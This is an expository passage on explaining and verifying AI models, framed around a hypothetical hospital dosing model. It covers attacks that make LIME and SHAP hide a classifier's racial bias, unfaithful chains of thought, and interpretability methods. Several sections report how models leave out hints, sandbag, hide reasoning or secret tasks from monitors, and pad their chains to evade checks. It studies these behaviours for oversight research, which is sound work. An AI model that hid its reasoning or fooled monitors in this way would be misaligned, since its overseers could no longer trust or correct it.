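The researchers tested this on three datasets, covering 6,172 American defendants with COMPAS scores, 1,994 communities with their crime rates, and 1,000 German loan applicants. The biased classifier used only race in the first two datasets and only gender in the third. The harmless classifier used an irrelevant feature, which in the first two datasets was a made-up column of numbers unrelated to race.

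| Data | Cases where LIME was fooled | Cases where SHAP was fooled | How often the classifier built to fool SHAP kept the biased decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Loan applicants | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The classifiers built to fool LIME made the biased decision every time. Before the attack, LIME gave race a coefficient of −0.42 for one defendant and every other feature zero. After the attack, it gave race zero and the made-up column 0.42. The attack worked less well on SHAP when the harmless classifier used two made-up columns, because SHAP's scores must add up to a fixed total and spread across several features. In that case, the attack removed race from first place for only 67% of defendants.

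This result means that an explanation showing no bias is weak evidence when the supplier knows which tool the inspector will use. It doesn't show that LIME usually misdescribes ordinary models, since the classifier was deliberately designed to fool LIME, and it did not fool SHAP. An inspector would probably do better to change only the race in real records and see whether the decision changes, since such records are harder to tell from genuine ones.

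### The impossibility theorem

Honest models and better software may not solve the problem. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2024) proves that a large family of attribution methods has a limit no software can remove.

The theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline:

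$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\, f(X)$$

A feature attribution method is linear if, whenever the model adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

There are also two assumptions about the setting. First, the feature must vary continuously around the input, and the baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition.

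Now choose any two ways the model might behave near the input, such as its output rising with the feature or falling with it. Any rule that decides between them by looking only at the scores satisfies

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

Sensitivity is the rule's guaranteed chance of detecting the second behaviour when it is present, and specificity is its guaranteed chance of not reporting that behaviour when it is absent. No such rule can guarantee better results than a coin toss, which gives 0.5 for each.

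The proof is easiest to follow with one feature, such as a measurement of kidney function. Completeness then requires the score to equal the output for this patient minus the average output over the baseline. Two models can give this patient the same output even if, near the patient's value, one model's output rises as the measurement increases and the other's falls. The second model's outputs for very different patients can then be adjusted until the two averages match. Both models now have the same score, but their local behaviour is still opposite. A positive score therefore doesn't imply that increasing the feature increases the output, and a score of zero doesn't imply that the model ignores the feature.

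The theorem may describe a worst case that training rarely produces, so Bilodeau and colleagues looked for the effect in practice by training ten networks on each of eight datasets. They used the attribution scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing. These results suggest that the problem is not confined to the worst case, although the networks were small and none of them processed language.

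Despite the theorem, the usual methods describe linear models correctly, and a gradient correctly answers questions about sufficiently small changes. For larger changes, a user with a definite question can test the model directly by running it on many altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues consider ten pixels where a hospital's watermark appears on an X-ray, and a model whose output can't change faster than its input. About 20,000 runs are enough to detect, with over 90% probability and no false alarms, whether changing the pixels by up to 5% moves the output by more than 1%. Their formula gives five runs for a single pixel, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features. A direct check of this kind is more reliable than any table of scores for answering one definite question, such as whether kidney disease lowers the dose in a given prompt.

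### Explanations that come with a proof

João Marques-Silva, Alexey Ignatiev and colleagues drew a different conclusion from the weakness of scores. Their approach, formal explainability, replaces the scores with a statement that a computer can prove. *FAME* (2026), which builds on it, credits the central definition to a 2019 paper by Ignatiev and colleagues. An abductive explanation of an output is a minimal set of features $A$ whose values guarantee it:

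$$\forall x' :\; \left(x'_j = x_j \text{ for every } j \in A\right) \Rightarrow M(x') = M(x)$$

Fixing the values of the features in the set guarantees that the output stays the same, whatever values the other features take within their allowed ranges. The set is minimal if removing any feature from it breaks this guarantee.

For the patient with both facts, kidney disease alone is not enough to guarantee Model A's output, because the output would fall from 1 to 0 if the patient were under 75. Age alone is not enough either. The only abductive explanation therefore contains both facts, and it covers only patients exactly like this one. For the patient with neither fact, "no kidney disease" guarantees that Model A subtracts nothing, at any age. "Not over 75" also guarantees it, so this output has two explanations. For Model B, the same patient's explanation needs both "no kidney disease" and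 "not over 75". A shorter explanation covers more inputs, and for those inputs it is verification in the strict sense.

*Slice and Explain* (2026) describes how to compute such a set. The program starts with all the features fixed. For each feature in turn, it checks whether the output could change if that feature and those already released were free to take any allowed values. If the output could not change, the program releases the feature. Otherwise, it keeps the feature fixed. Twenty features require twenty checks, whereas exact Shapley values require roughly one million model runs.

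But each of those questions is about infinitely many inputs, so the program needs a verifier to answer it and can only handle networks small enough for that verifier. If the verifier returns "unknown", the program has to keep the feature, and the explanation stays true but may be longer than necessary. *FAME* accepts longer explanations in exchange for speed. It reports the first approximate abductive explanations for a ResNet, a standard image classifier, on the small pictures of the CIFAR-10 collection, where exact methods become intractable. This is real progress, but that network is still far smaller than a large language model.

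*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper by Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), argues, much as Rudin did, that a second model built to explain an opaque one is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. This is a good argument against surrogates meant to stand in for the whole model, but an explanation that covers only part of the model can still be exactly faithful. "No kidney disease guarantees no reduction" is exactly true of Model A, for example, though it leaves most of the model undescribed. Afroogh and colleagues want researchers to replace explanation with verification, by which they mean having experts check a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. Most of that is testing and has the same limits as other testing.

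### Which output, and which words?

Researchers developed most of these methods for models that take a few dozen features or a fixed grid of pixels and output one label. A language model takes text of varying length and outputs a sequence of tokens. According to *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (2026), leading models accept prompts of up to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Computing exact Shapley values for $n$ tokens takes $2^n$ model evaluations, or about $10^{301}$ for a prompt of a thousand tokens.

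Scoring larger pieces of text reduces the number of runs needed. *Shapley in Context* (2026) explains a language model's ratings of company risk reports by treating each heading as one feature. An average report has five headings, so 32 runs cover every combination. Other methods save time by assuming that only a few combinations of words matter, and *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) reports evidence that this is often true. If the software samples a new reply at each run, $v(S)$ changes between runs and the scores no longer add up to the total. *llmSHAP* (2025) shows that storing and reusing each reply restores the axioms, though the scores then explain only that set of replies.

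What the scores should explain is less obvious. Suppose the dosing model replies "4 g per day". When it generates "day", its input includes both the question and its own words "4 g per", and "per" makes "day" easy to predict. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, measured this effect with Integrated Gradients on 120 general-knowledge questions. The model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the total attribution, the question 25%, the standing instructions 10%, and the markers that format the conversation the rest. Concluding from this that the question hardly mattered would be what Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy, because the question may have determined those earlier tokens.

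Holding the earlier words fixed and scoring only the prompt gives a different ranking of the prompt's tokens. On average, the two rankings shared only 56% of their top five tokens. The ranking also depends on whether the method explains a token's probability or the logarithm of that probability. Rankings from these two choices had a correlation of only 0.47. A hospital that receives a highlighted question from its supplier would need to know which of these quantities the supplier chose. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) links the scores across steps to follow influence through the model's own words. This improved faithfulness over the methods it builds on in all 40 of its comparisons on two sets of questions, by 11% on average.

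Nguyen also notes that Integrated Gradients is not complete on the model used in these experiments. The model sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, and when the choice of sub-networks changes along the path from the baseline, the output jumps in a way the gradient doesn't capture. The impossibility theorem assumes completeness, so strictly it doesn't apply here. That hardly helps the method, because completeness was supposed to be a reason to use it.

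### Faithfulness tests on language models

Most tests of faithfulness delete words. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes the two usual measures. Comprehensiveness is how much the model's score for its original reply falls when the tester removes the words with the highest attributions. Sufficiency is how well those words alone support the reply. A good attribution should at least beat random scores.

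*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) found that an earlier version of these tests was unfair. It kept each word with a probability equal to its score, so a method that gave high scores to everything kept more of the text. On film reviews, random scores kept about 80 words and gradient methods about 20. With more text kept, the random scores did better than the gradient methods on sufficiency. Huang and Chan made every method keep the same expected number of words and repeated the comparison on Llama and Mistral models with seven or eight billion parameters.

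With this correction, every method beat random scores on sufficiency on average. The methods did much worse on comprehensiveness. For one of the two models, random scores averaged 0.499 and the eight methods averaged between 0.490 and 0.520. The methods showed an advantage only when the test kept more than about half of the words. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the methods rank the most important words wrongly or the model needs more context to do the task. Nguyen's results are better. Removing the top-ranked tokens did more damage than removing random ones for 91% of the output tokens tested. The scores therefore contain some information, but a tool that is supposed to find the cause of a fatal dose needs to do much more than beat random scores.

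The methods seem to do worst when the evidence is spread out. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) reports that, on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, all the competing methods degraded sharply on film reviews, where many words together carry the opinion, although its own method did not. The evidence in a question about a frail patient who takes six other drugs is probably spread out too. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) scored features inside a language model and compared the scores with known changes to the text. The scores picked out the effect of inserting an opinion word fairly well (AUROC 0.79), but were barely better than guessing when a word had been deleted (AUROC 0.52). This weakness is worrying for the dosing model because the dangerous case is often a fact that the reply failed to take into account.

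Deletion tests also have faults. Suppose the prompt includes a page from the hospital's drug handbook and the tester removes it. The model may still answer "4 grams" from what it learned in training, so the page will seem to have had no influence even if the model had relied on it. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) found this limit in every method it tested. Text with parts deleted is also unlike what the model normally reads, the same weakness that Slack and colleagues exploited. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore requires, for faithfulness, that the model has seen such altered inputs in training. A developer can meet that condition by masking parts of the text while training the model. A hospital that buys a finished model can't, but it can replace "bad kidneys" with "healthy kidneys",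 which keeps the question natural, and compare the two doses.

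## Can a language model explain its own answers truthfully?

Feature attributions come from a separate program, but a language model can also write explanations itself. If the dosing model recommends 3 grams of paracetamol and the nurse asks why, it may write that it lowered the limit because of the patient's kidney disease. Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Unlike a justification written afterwards, a chain of thought can help produce the answer.

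### Justifications after the fact

Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that the justification a model gives for its answer is not an explanation of how it reached that answer. The software produces the justification by running the model again, and the model does not consult a record of the earlier calculation. The justification therefore deserves no more trust than the answer itself. Asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt may improve the answer, but the explanation still has no reliable connection to the calculation.

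Sarkar gives the example of New York lawyers who submitted a court brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. The lawyers had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT whether they were real. It replied that they were real and appeared in legal databases.

Sarkar also calls a true self-explanation "theoretically impossible" if the model has no access to information about how it produced the answer. But a transformer may have some of this information, because it draws on intermediate results from reading the question and writing the answer while it writes its justification. Nothing guarantees that it reports this information accurately. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites a study of 18 leading models by Mayne and colleagues. According to the study's title, self-explanations help predict what models do. A justification can help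 with prediction and still leave out a cause of the answer, so the hospital should still test it by editing the question.

A justification can be useful even if it reveals nothing about the model, as with Fok and Weld's maze. For example, a person who asks for a spreadsheet formula can check the model's description against the formula itself.

### Reasoning before the answer

A different chain of thought can lead to a different answer because a model reads its own earlier tokens. Writing out steps also lets the model do longer calculations, since it usually does a fixed amount of computation per token. A model that can't convert "two 500 mg tablets every four hours" into a daily total in one step may manage it by first writing "1 gram per dose, 6 doses".

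A chain of thought can still misrepresent how the model reached its answer, and Davies and Bearman distinguish three ways this can happen. The model may settle on an answer as soon as it has read the prompt and then write a plausible argument for it. It may need the extra tokens for a calculation that the text doesn't describe. Or the choice and order of the words may contain a hidden code, which researchers call steganography.

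Different tests detect these faults. Researchers can delete part of a chain of thought or insert a mistake and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the answer probably did not depend on that text. They can also reword the chain without changing its meaning. If the model then does worse, its performance depended partly on the exact wording. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tried such changes on Claude models and found that how much the chain influenced the answer varied substantially between tasks.

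### The hint test

In the standard test for made-up arguments, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. The score is the share of these switches where it does.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they gave models worked examples whose correct answers were positioned in a pattern, or attributed an answer to an authority. These cues systematically changed the models' answers on tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, but the models' written reasoning never mentioned the cues.

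In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. They used six kinds of hint:

| Hint | Where the suggested answer comes from |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The opinion of a person |
| Consistency | An answer the model supposedly gave earlier |
| Visual pattern | A mark beside one option |
| Metadata | Data attached to the question |
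| Grader hacking | The code that will grade the reply |
| Unethical information | Information obtained improperly |

When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a long chain of thought is not a sign of a faithful one. Training the models with rewards for correct answers raised these rates modestly before they levelled off.

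These percentages are somewhat uncertain because a model's answer can also change by chance. Suppose a hint seems to change 200 answers, and the chain of thought mentions it for 50 of them, or 25%. If 40 of the other 150 answers would have changed without the hint, they shouldn't be counted, and the true rate is 50 out of 160, or 31%. Correcting for chance would hardly raise a rate of 25% enough to be reassuring.

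### Newer models

Young repeated the test in March 2026 on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers. When a hint changed its answer, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale mentioned the hint 89.9% of the time, and ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash did so 39.7% of the time. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. Across all models, the rate was lowest for consistency hints (35.5%) and sycophancy hints (53.9%). The low rate for sycophancy hints is a problem for the hospital, since a nurse who types "I was going to give 6 grams, is that right?" is supplying one.

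The best rate is far above the 39% that Chen and colleagues measured for an earlier DeepSeek model. Differences in prompts or grading may explain part of the gap. Young found that three ways of grading the same replies gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and on sycophancy hints some graders agreed only slightly more often than chance. A 12.9-point difference seems too small to explain the whole gap, so newer open models are probably more faithful on this test.

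In a simple keyword search, about 87.5% of the chains acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, although a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. A nurse who reads only the answer would usually not see the acknowledgement. Developers often withhold the raw chain, partly because competitors could train models on it, and may show a summary instead.

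The evidence on the most capable models is mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that a second model is substantially worse at detecting misbehaviour from Astra's chains of thought than from GPT-5.6 Sol's. The tests include planted hints and other tasks, such as detecting when the model cheats on a coding problem. Most of the decline came from shorter chains, some of them empty, and the gap narrowed when OpenAI compared chains of similar length. The gap persisted in "Patient Opinion", a test on health questions, where a planted change shifted Astra's answers but the reasons in its chains looked independent of the change. However, Astra's final answers in that test mentioned the change more often than Sol's did.

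Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic's audits still consistently find unfaithful reasoning, but that it has become less common in Anthropic's more powerful models. Google DeepMind describes Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, though still legible. The companies use different tests, so 2026 has no common admission rate to compare with the 2025 rates of 25% and 39%.

### Do answers follow from their chains?

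A chain of thought could mention every influence on the answer and still be a poor guide to it. Wadhwa and colleagues measured this with BEAVER, their method for bounding the probability of an unacceptable reply. They sampled 50 chains for each of 10 hostile prompts per task from two reasoning models, then held each chain fixed and bounded the probability that the answer would be acceptable. A chain counted as safe if its decision was to refuse a request for toxic text, or if the last code drafted in it passed the security check. An answer counted as risky if its probability of being acceptable was provably below 0.9.

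| Model | Task | Safe chains | Risky answers after safe chains | Risky answers after other chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Toxic text | 103 | 5.8% | 58% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Toxic text | 301 | 3.0% | 51% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Insecure code | 49 | 22% | 49% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Insecure code | 164 | 49% | 85% |

On toxic text, a decision to refuse was strong evidence that the answer would not be provably risky. But BEAVER could certify only 45 of the 103 answers as safe for the first model and one of the 301 for the second, so a decision to refuse did not prove that the answer was safe. On code, the risk was lower after a safe chain of thought but still high.

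In the code cases that Wadhwa and colleagues inspected, the code in the chain stopped before the insecure line, which appeared only in the answer. The chain had not revealed the risk, but there was no sign that the model had planned a safe program and then written a dangerous one. A dosing chain could likewise cover the kidneys correctly and end before the model chooses the number of tablets.

### The case for reading chains anyway

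Many safety researchers accept these findings and still want to monitor chains of thought. Korbak and colleagues argued for this in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), as did Emmons and colleagues the same year. A monitor, usually another language model, needs only enough information to notice a particular kind of misbehaviour, which may be one revealing sentence rather than a complete account of the computation.

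In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe the distinction Emmons and colleagues rely on. A chain of thought may only rationalise an answer the model could have given immediately, or it may be part of the computation because the task is too hard for the model to do without writing. A model that needs to write down its plan can't easily keep the plan out of the text. Low scores on the hint test are weaker evidence against monitoring these harder tasks, since using a hint to pick option B takes almost no reasoning.

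An experiment by OpenAI supports this argument. GPT-6 Astra had to do a programming task while secretly solving a maths problem and hiding the numerical answer in its code. The researchers chose problems that took it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra could solve them, but a monitor that saw both its chain of thought and its actions always detected the secret task. The monitor was set up to look for irrelevant mathematics, which is easier than detecting an unknown plan.

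Chains of thought also help detect misbehaviour that looks like an honest mistake. If a model deliberately does badly on a test, its wrong answers may be indistinguishable from real mistakes, but the intention may appear in its chain of thought. In OpenAI's tests, monitors with access to the chain did substantially better overall than monitors given only actions and final outputs.

### How monitoring can fail

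Supporters of monitoring expect it to work only under certain conditions, one of which is that developers don't train models on how their chains look. Suppose a developer penalises the dosing model whenever its chain says "the nurse suggested 6 grams, so I will agree". The model can avoid the penalty by ignoring the nurse's suggestion, or by following it and leaving out the sentence, so training may remove the evidence without changing the behaviour.

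Rewarding only the final answer avoids this pressure but does not ensure that chains of thought are informative. When Chen and colleagues trained models in settings where exploiting a hint earned a reward, the models used the hints more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. OpenAI is fairly confident that it applied no significant direct pressure to Astra's chains, yet Astra's control over their content increased during training.

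OpenAI measures that control by giving the model instructions about its chain of thought, such as to avoid certain words. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. In one example, Astra had to answer a question about a public official without reasoning about the question. It filled its chain with text about sunlight, a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, and then answered correctly.

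The argument from necessity also weakens as models solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute estimated the length, in minutes, of competition maths problems that models can solve half the time without a chain of thought. The figure was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, though the institute warned that leaked problems may have inflated Astra's result. Future designs could move more of the reasoning into internal calculations that never become text, and chains of thought could drift into a shorthand that people can't read.

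Astra can hide deliberate errors from a monitor that reads only its chain of thought. When OpenAI told it to answer some questions about dangerous knowledge wrongly and avoid detection, such a monitor caught less than 11% of the errors, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These results show what Astra can do when instructed. In OpenAI's other tests, it was less likely than its predecessor to break safety rules. But in a hacking test, Astra wrote less in its chain of thought when told only that a monitor would read it, and some successful attacks had no chain of thought at all. A monitor that also saw Astra's actions caught every attack.

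### How much a chain proves

Even a chain of thought that accurately reflects a model's reasoning helps only if the person or model reading it can recognise its errors. Li and colleagues gave a panel of three language models some code, another model's security analysis of it, and the correct answer. Three models produced 34 incorrect analyses in total, and the panel labelled only 4 of them as incorrect. In one case it accepted a claim that hidden null characters would cause a buffer overflow, although the functions involved all stop at the same null character.

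The numbers also favour incriminating chains as evidence. Suppose the dosing model gives 1,000 replies, and in 20 of them it follows a nurse's mistaken suggestion instead of the patient's data. Assume that the chain also appears to defer to the nurse in 10 of the other 980 replies, for instance because the model considers the suggestion and then rejects it. The value of reading the chains then depends on how often the model mentions a suggestion that really influenced it:

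| How often the chain mentions a real influence | Influenced replies among the suspicious chains | Influenced replies among the innocent-looking chains |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5 of 15 (33%) | 15 of 985 (1.5%) |
| 90% | 18 of 28 (64%) | 2 of 972 (0.2%) |

Before anyone reads a chain, the chance that a given reply followed the mistaken suggestion is 2%. At the lower rate, a suspicious chain raises this chance to 33%, while an innocent-looking one lowers it only to 1.5%. At the higher rate, an innocent-looking chain is much stronger evidence that the reply did not follow the suggestion, but the hospital would have to know that the rate applies to its own model and to this kind of influence. A rate measured with planted hints may be far too high for a model that has learned to leave out what a monitor looks for.

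An incriminating chain of thought can also help disprove a general claim about the model. If the model writes that it is ignoring the patient's kidney disease to please the nurse, and changing only the nurse's suggestion changes the dose, the hospital has refuted the claim that the model never does this. No number of innocent-looking chains could establish that claim. The hospital can use suspicious chains to choose which replies a pharmacist should check first, but the pharmacist still needs to check a random sample of the rest.

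## Can reverse-engineering a network verify its behaviour?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out a model's algorithm from its weights instead of asking the model to explain itself. The most ambitious hope is that someone who knew every part of the algorithm could check that no part produces unwanted behaviour, including behaviour that no test has triggered.

Such knowledge could support verification in the strict sense. Let $M(w)$ be the probability that the dosing model answers prompt $w$ with an overdose. Suppose researchers find a much simpler algorithm $A$ that estimates this probability, and prove that

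$$|M(w) - A(w)| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } w \in D$$

If $A(w)$ never exceeds 0.00005 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.00005, the probability of an overdose is at most one in 10,000 for every prompt in $D$. People could inspect $A$ as they would the clinic's chest-pain score. It is hard to find an $A$ that is both simple enough to reason about and close enough to the model for $\varepsilon$ to be small.

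### Features, circuits and interventions

Researchers start from the model's activations, the numbers its neurons output while it processes a text. Some neurons respond to a single recognisable concept, but most neurons in language models respond to a mix of unrelated words and concepts, as Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, recounts in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). The usual explanation is that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept as a pattern across many neurons, which researchers call a feature.

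A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to find these patterns. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard equations. If $x$ is the list of activations at one point in the model, the autoencoder computes a much longer list $z$ and then uses it to rebuild $x$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\text{enc}}x + b^{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W^{\text{dec}}z + b^{\text{dec}}$$

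Each number in $z$ measures how strongly one feature is present, and the matching column of $W^{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's pattern, or direction. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1\right]$$

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activations. The second penalises the sum of the numbers in $z$, which pushes most of them to zero, so only a few features describe each text.

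Suppose a model has two neurons and three features: kidney disease with direction (1, 0), old age with (0, 1) and liver disease with (0.6, 0.8). The activations (3, 4) could mean kidney disease at strength 3 and old age at strength 4, or liver disease at strength 5. Both descriptions reproduce the activations exactly, but the loss is lower for liver disease because its strength is 5, while the other two strengths add up to 7. If the patient is actually old and has kidney disease, the autoencoder has found a simpler but wrong description. Collisions like this should be rarer in a model with thousands of neurons, but the loss is still lower for short descriptions, whether or not they are true.

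A person or another language model names a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. Researchers then try to connect features into circuits, the parts of the network that carry out a particular task. In Amodei's example, a model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin".

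The evidence for a circuit comes from interventions. Researchers can remove a feature, strengthen it, or replace it with its value from another prompt, and see whether the output changes as the proposed circuit predicts. Replacing "Texas" with "California" should change the answer to "Sacramento". When Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations. Such an intervention is better evidence than a highlighted word because it changes the computation, but it covers only the prompts on which somebody tries it.

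### A proof about the largest of four numbers

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) makes the closest link between reverse-engineering and proof. The team (not the one that model-checked trimmed language models) trained 151 very small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each had one layer and used only the attention operation, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

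The researchers found that these models pick the largest number by using attention to give larger numbers exponentially more weight. On average, each number gets about 3.4 times the weight of the number one below it. The model then copies the number with the most weight. If the inputs are 63, 62, 10 and 5, about 77% of the weight goes to 63 and nearly all the rest to 62, so the output is 63.

They used this understanding to prove lower bounds on accuracy, averaged over all possible inputs. The table gives three of their 102 proof strategies.

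| How the proof works | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on all 16.8 million sequences | 99.9% | about 140 trillion |
| Check only sequences with up to three different numbers | 95.3% | about 34 million |
| Also group small numbers together and assume the worst case for each group | 70.2% | about 2 million |

The proof in the middle row relies on a mathematical property of these transformers. If the model gets all the relevant simpler versions of a sequence right, it must get the original right too. To cover the sequence 5, 20, 63, 10, for instance, the proof checks simpler ones such as 5, 5, 63, 10 and 20, 20, 63, 10. Going from four numbers to ten would multiply the work of the brute-force proof by about 170 billion, but that of the middle proof by only about six, according to the formulas for how much computation each proof needs.

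Shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees because they replaced parts of the model with approximations and assumed the worst case for the resulting error. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was tighter for models that the approximation fitted better. The tightness of the guarantee therefore also measures how good an explanation is, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for this purpose.

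The main obstacle is that small errors accumulate. If a hundred errors of size 1 have random signs, their total is usually around 10, but a proof that doesn't use any information about the signs has to allow for 100. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even with a one-layer network. When they approximated each of four matrices separately, the error bound they could prove was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors don't build up in a real network. For future work, they suggest assuming that the errors behave typically, but this would give an estimate rather than a proof.

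*Evaluating Explanations* lists two follow-ups, by Wu and colleagues in 2024 and Jaburi and colleagues in 2025. Wu and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer that combine elements of a mathematical group. Their guarantee took about a third as long to compute as checking every input. These are proofs about whole networks, unlike the local robustness certificates for image classifiers. But a language model has dozens of layers for errors to pass through, and nobody has a formula for the right answer to most prompts.

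### What sparse autoencoders leave out

To reverse-engineer large models, researchers mostly rely on sparse autoencoders, which may find only a small fraction of a model's concepts. Amodei wrote in 2025 that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If so, Anthropic had found at most about 3% of Sonnet's.

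Another measure is explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the rebuilt version captures. In experiments by Korznikov and colleagues on real language models, ordinary autoencoders captured about 85%. This figure doesn't measure how much of the model's behaviour they explain, because a feature that appears in one prompt in a million contributes almost nothing to the variance, even if it triggers a fatal dose.

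Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial activations from 3,200 features they chose themselves. The most common feature appeared in about one sample in 16, and the rarest in about three in a million. Four leading types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. Missing the rare ones is a problem for safety, because meeting a reliability target of one failure in 10,000 depends on how a model handles rare cases.

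The researchers then restricted some autoencoders for real models so that parts of them stayed random or close to random. These did almost as well as normal autoencoders on the usual tests. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for how easily their features could be interpreted, and 0.73 against 0.72 for using features to edit the model's knowledge. In one version, the directions could still move some way from their random starting points, so it may have learned more than the name "random baseline" suggests. Even so, the result shows that good scores on these tests are weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's real features. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that autoencoders often got similar scores on trained language models and on ones with random weights. Adebayo and colleagues found a similar failure in some saliency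 maps when they randomised an image classifier.

### When a simpler probe does better

An incomplete set of features could still be useful. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this in a project that Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues described in March 2025. The task was to use a model's activations to detect harmful requests, including those disguised with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals.

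The team compared sparse autoencoders with a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations and checks whether it exceeds a threshold. They trained both detectors on some jailbreaks and tested them on others. The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. No single autoencoder feature could fit the training examples. A combination of about 20 could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

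Linear probes trained on the autoencoder's rebuilt activations did worse on new jailbreaks than probes trained on the original activations. The autoencoder had apparently discarded some of the information that distinguishes harmful requests.

The autoencoders did help the team notice that harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether they ended in brackets. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that simple methods could do similar debugging, and that adding autoencoders to them did not consistently improve concept detection. After its own results and similar ones, the Google DeepMind team lowered the priority of autoencoder research but did not abandon it.

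These findings count against one way of dividing a model into parts, but not against looking inside it, since the winning probe also reads activations. But a probe needs labelled examples of what it is meant to detect, and it doesn't show how the model uses that information. The hospital could train one to detect questions about kidney disease and still not know whether the model lowers the dose.

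### Several circuits for the same behaviour

A circuit that passes every test may not be the only one that does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined networks small enough that they could list every possibility. One network computed XOR, the logical function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be computed from simpler steps in several ways, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

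The network had two hidden layers of three neurons. The researchers tested every subset of its neurons and connections with the rest removed, and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR without error. On average, each circuit's neurons could be interpreted as logical steps in about 536 different ways, all consistent with the activations. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that responded to interventions exactly as each algorithm predicted. Both algorithms had such matches, in 159 places altogether.

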